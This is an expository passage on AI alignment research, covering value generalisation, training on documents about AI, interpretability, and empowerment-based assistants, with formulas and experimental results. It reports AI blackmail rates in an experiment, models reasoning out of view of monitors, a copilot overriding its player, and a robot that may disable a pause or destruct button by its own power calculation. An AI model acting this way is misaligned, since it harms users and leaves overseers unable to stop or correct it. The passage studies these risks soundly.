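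Training on the same good behaviour can also produce different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents differed. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't determine a person's reward from behaviour alone. Developers face a similar difficulty with a trained machine, since its good conduct is compatible with more than one set of values.

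Results on such documents conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. On realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI did not differ substantially from those trained on documents about misaligned AI. Both findings may be right, since the two companies used different models and documents, but they give a designer little reason to assume that a disposition will last.

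Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that models are getting harder to check because newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers therefore learn less from reading what a model writes and increasingly have to examine its internal activity. The machine's payoff in an assistance game is given by a formula that anyone can read, but the developers of a trained assistant have to infer its aims from evidence, much as the assistant infers the user's.

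### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach keeps the machine in the person's service but asks it to infer less. Instead of working out what she wants, it helps her to be able to do more. The usual measure is empowerment, which says how much influence a person's actions have on what happens:

ℰ(s) = the largest possible value of I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of her actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one by knowing the other. If actions have predictable results, her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. Someone who can reach two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, and someone who can reach four has 2 bits.

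Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added this quantity to a machine's reward:

R(s) = R₀(s) + c · ℰ(s)

R₀ covers other requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. They tested the idea in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person and a robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. With the person in the centre of the grid, the results were:

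| How the robot helped | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference worked best when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the true one. When inference failed, the robot had put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside the block and did nothing that could have revealed the mistake. A robot that valued her empowerment would have moved the block.

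Du and colleagues also had twenty people play Lunar Lander with an automatic copilot, which earned reward for landing at the right site but couldn't see where the site was. Adding a rough estimate of empowerment to that reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mainly by keeping the craft steady. When they made c too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more options than one that has landed. The method requires a model of what the person can do and how the world responds, though not a list of goals. The designer also has to decide how much options matter compared with results.

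Many of those options may be useless to the person. In 2024, Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed measuring the influence she has when she behaves as she actually does:

ℰ = E[Σ γᵗ · I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜᴴ is her action at step t and s⁺ is a later state. They proved that, when the machine gives enough weight to the distant future,

average reward ≥ (e/β) · √ℰ.

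More influence therefore guarantees a higher minimum for her reward, averaged over a very wide range of possible reward functions. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that every state is reachable, and that every reward function in that range is equally likely to be hers.

The last assumption acts as a prior over θ. For example, a person in a corridor can already enter room A, and a machine can open either a door to rooms B and C or a door to room D, but not both. If the machine maximises her options, it opens the first door, because that gives her three rooms to choose from instead of two. If she is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, this gives her what she wants 75% of the time instead of 50%. But if there is a 60% chance that she wants D, and the other rooms are equally likely, opening the first door succeeds only 40% of the time and opening the second 73%. The machine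 opens the first door in both cases, as if it had a belief about what she wants, although it never updates one.

Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated partner that imitated people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the partner's reward and 69 when it acted at random. Their method also scored highest in the two other kitchens they tried, but they didn't test it with real people. They note that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child rules out many possible holidays for a family, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child. They also note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a machine that takes control away from someone. The designer therefore still chooses whether the machine helps a person, even when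 the machine doesn't need to know what that person wants.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extend the idea to many people. Their robot forms no belief about anyone's actual goal. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals g and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve g if they pursued it. It then calculates

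X = Σ V(g)^ζ,

and the person's power is log₂ X. The researchers set ζ at 2 so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or no power.

The robot adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low, both now and later. If two people each have X = 2, the total is 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1, so the total is above 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot also favours better actions without always taking the best one, in case the measure leaves out something important about power.

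In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

The robot still needs a model of the human, including assumptions about how rational people are, what they do from habit, and what they expect of one another. For example, with ζ = 2, the robot offers a person with rationality β about e^β − 1 options, because too many would lead to mistakes. That is about 6 options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3, so a robot that underestimates someone's rationality will offer too few.

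These assumptions also affect whether people can stop the robot. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to keep a pause button working in most cases, since the button gives people another option. They expect it to disable a button that would destroy it, because it couldn't help people afterwards, unless it estimates that they are very unlikely to press the button. It may disable the pause button too if it calculates that it adds a great deal to people's power. That calculation relies on its model of people, so if the model is wrong, people may be unable to pause the robot.
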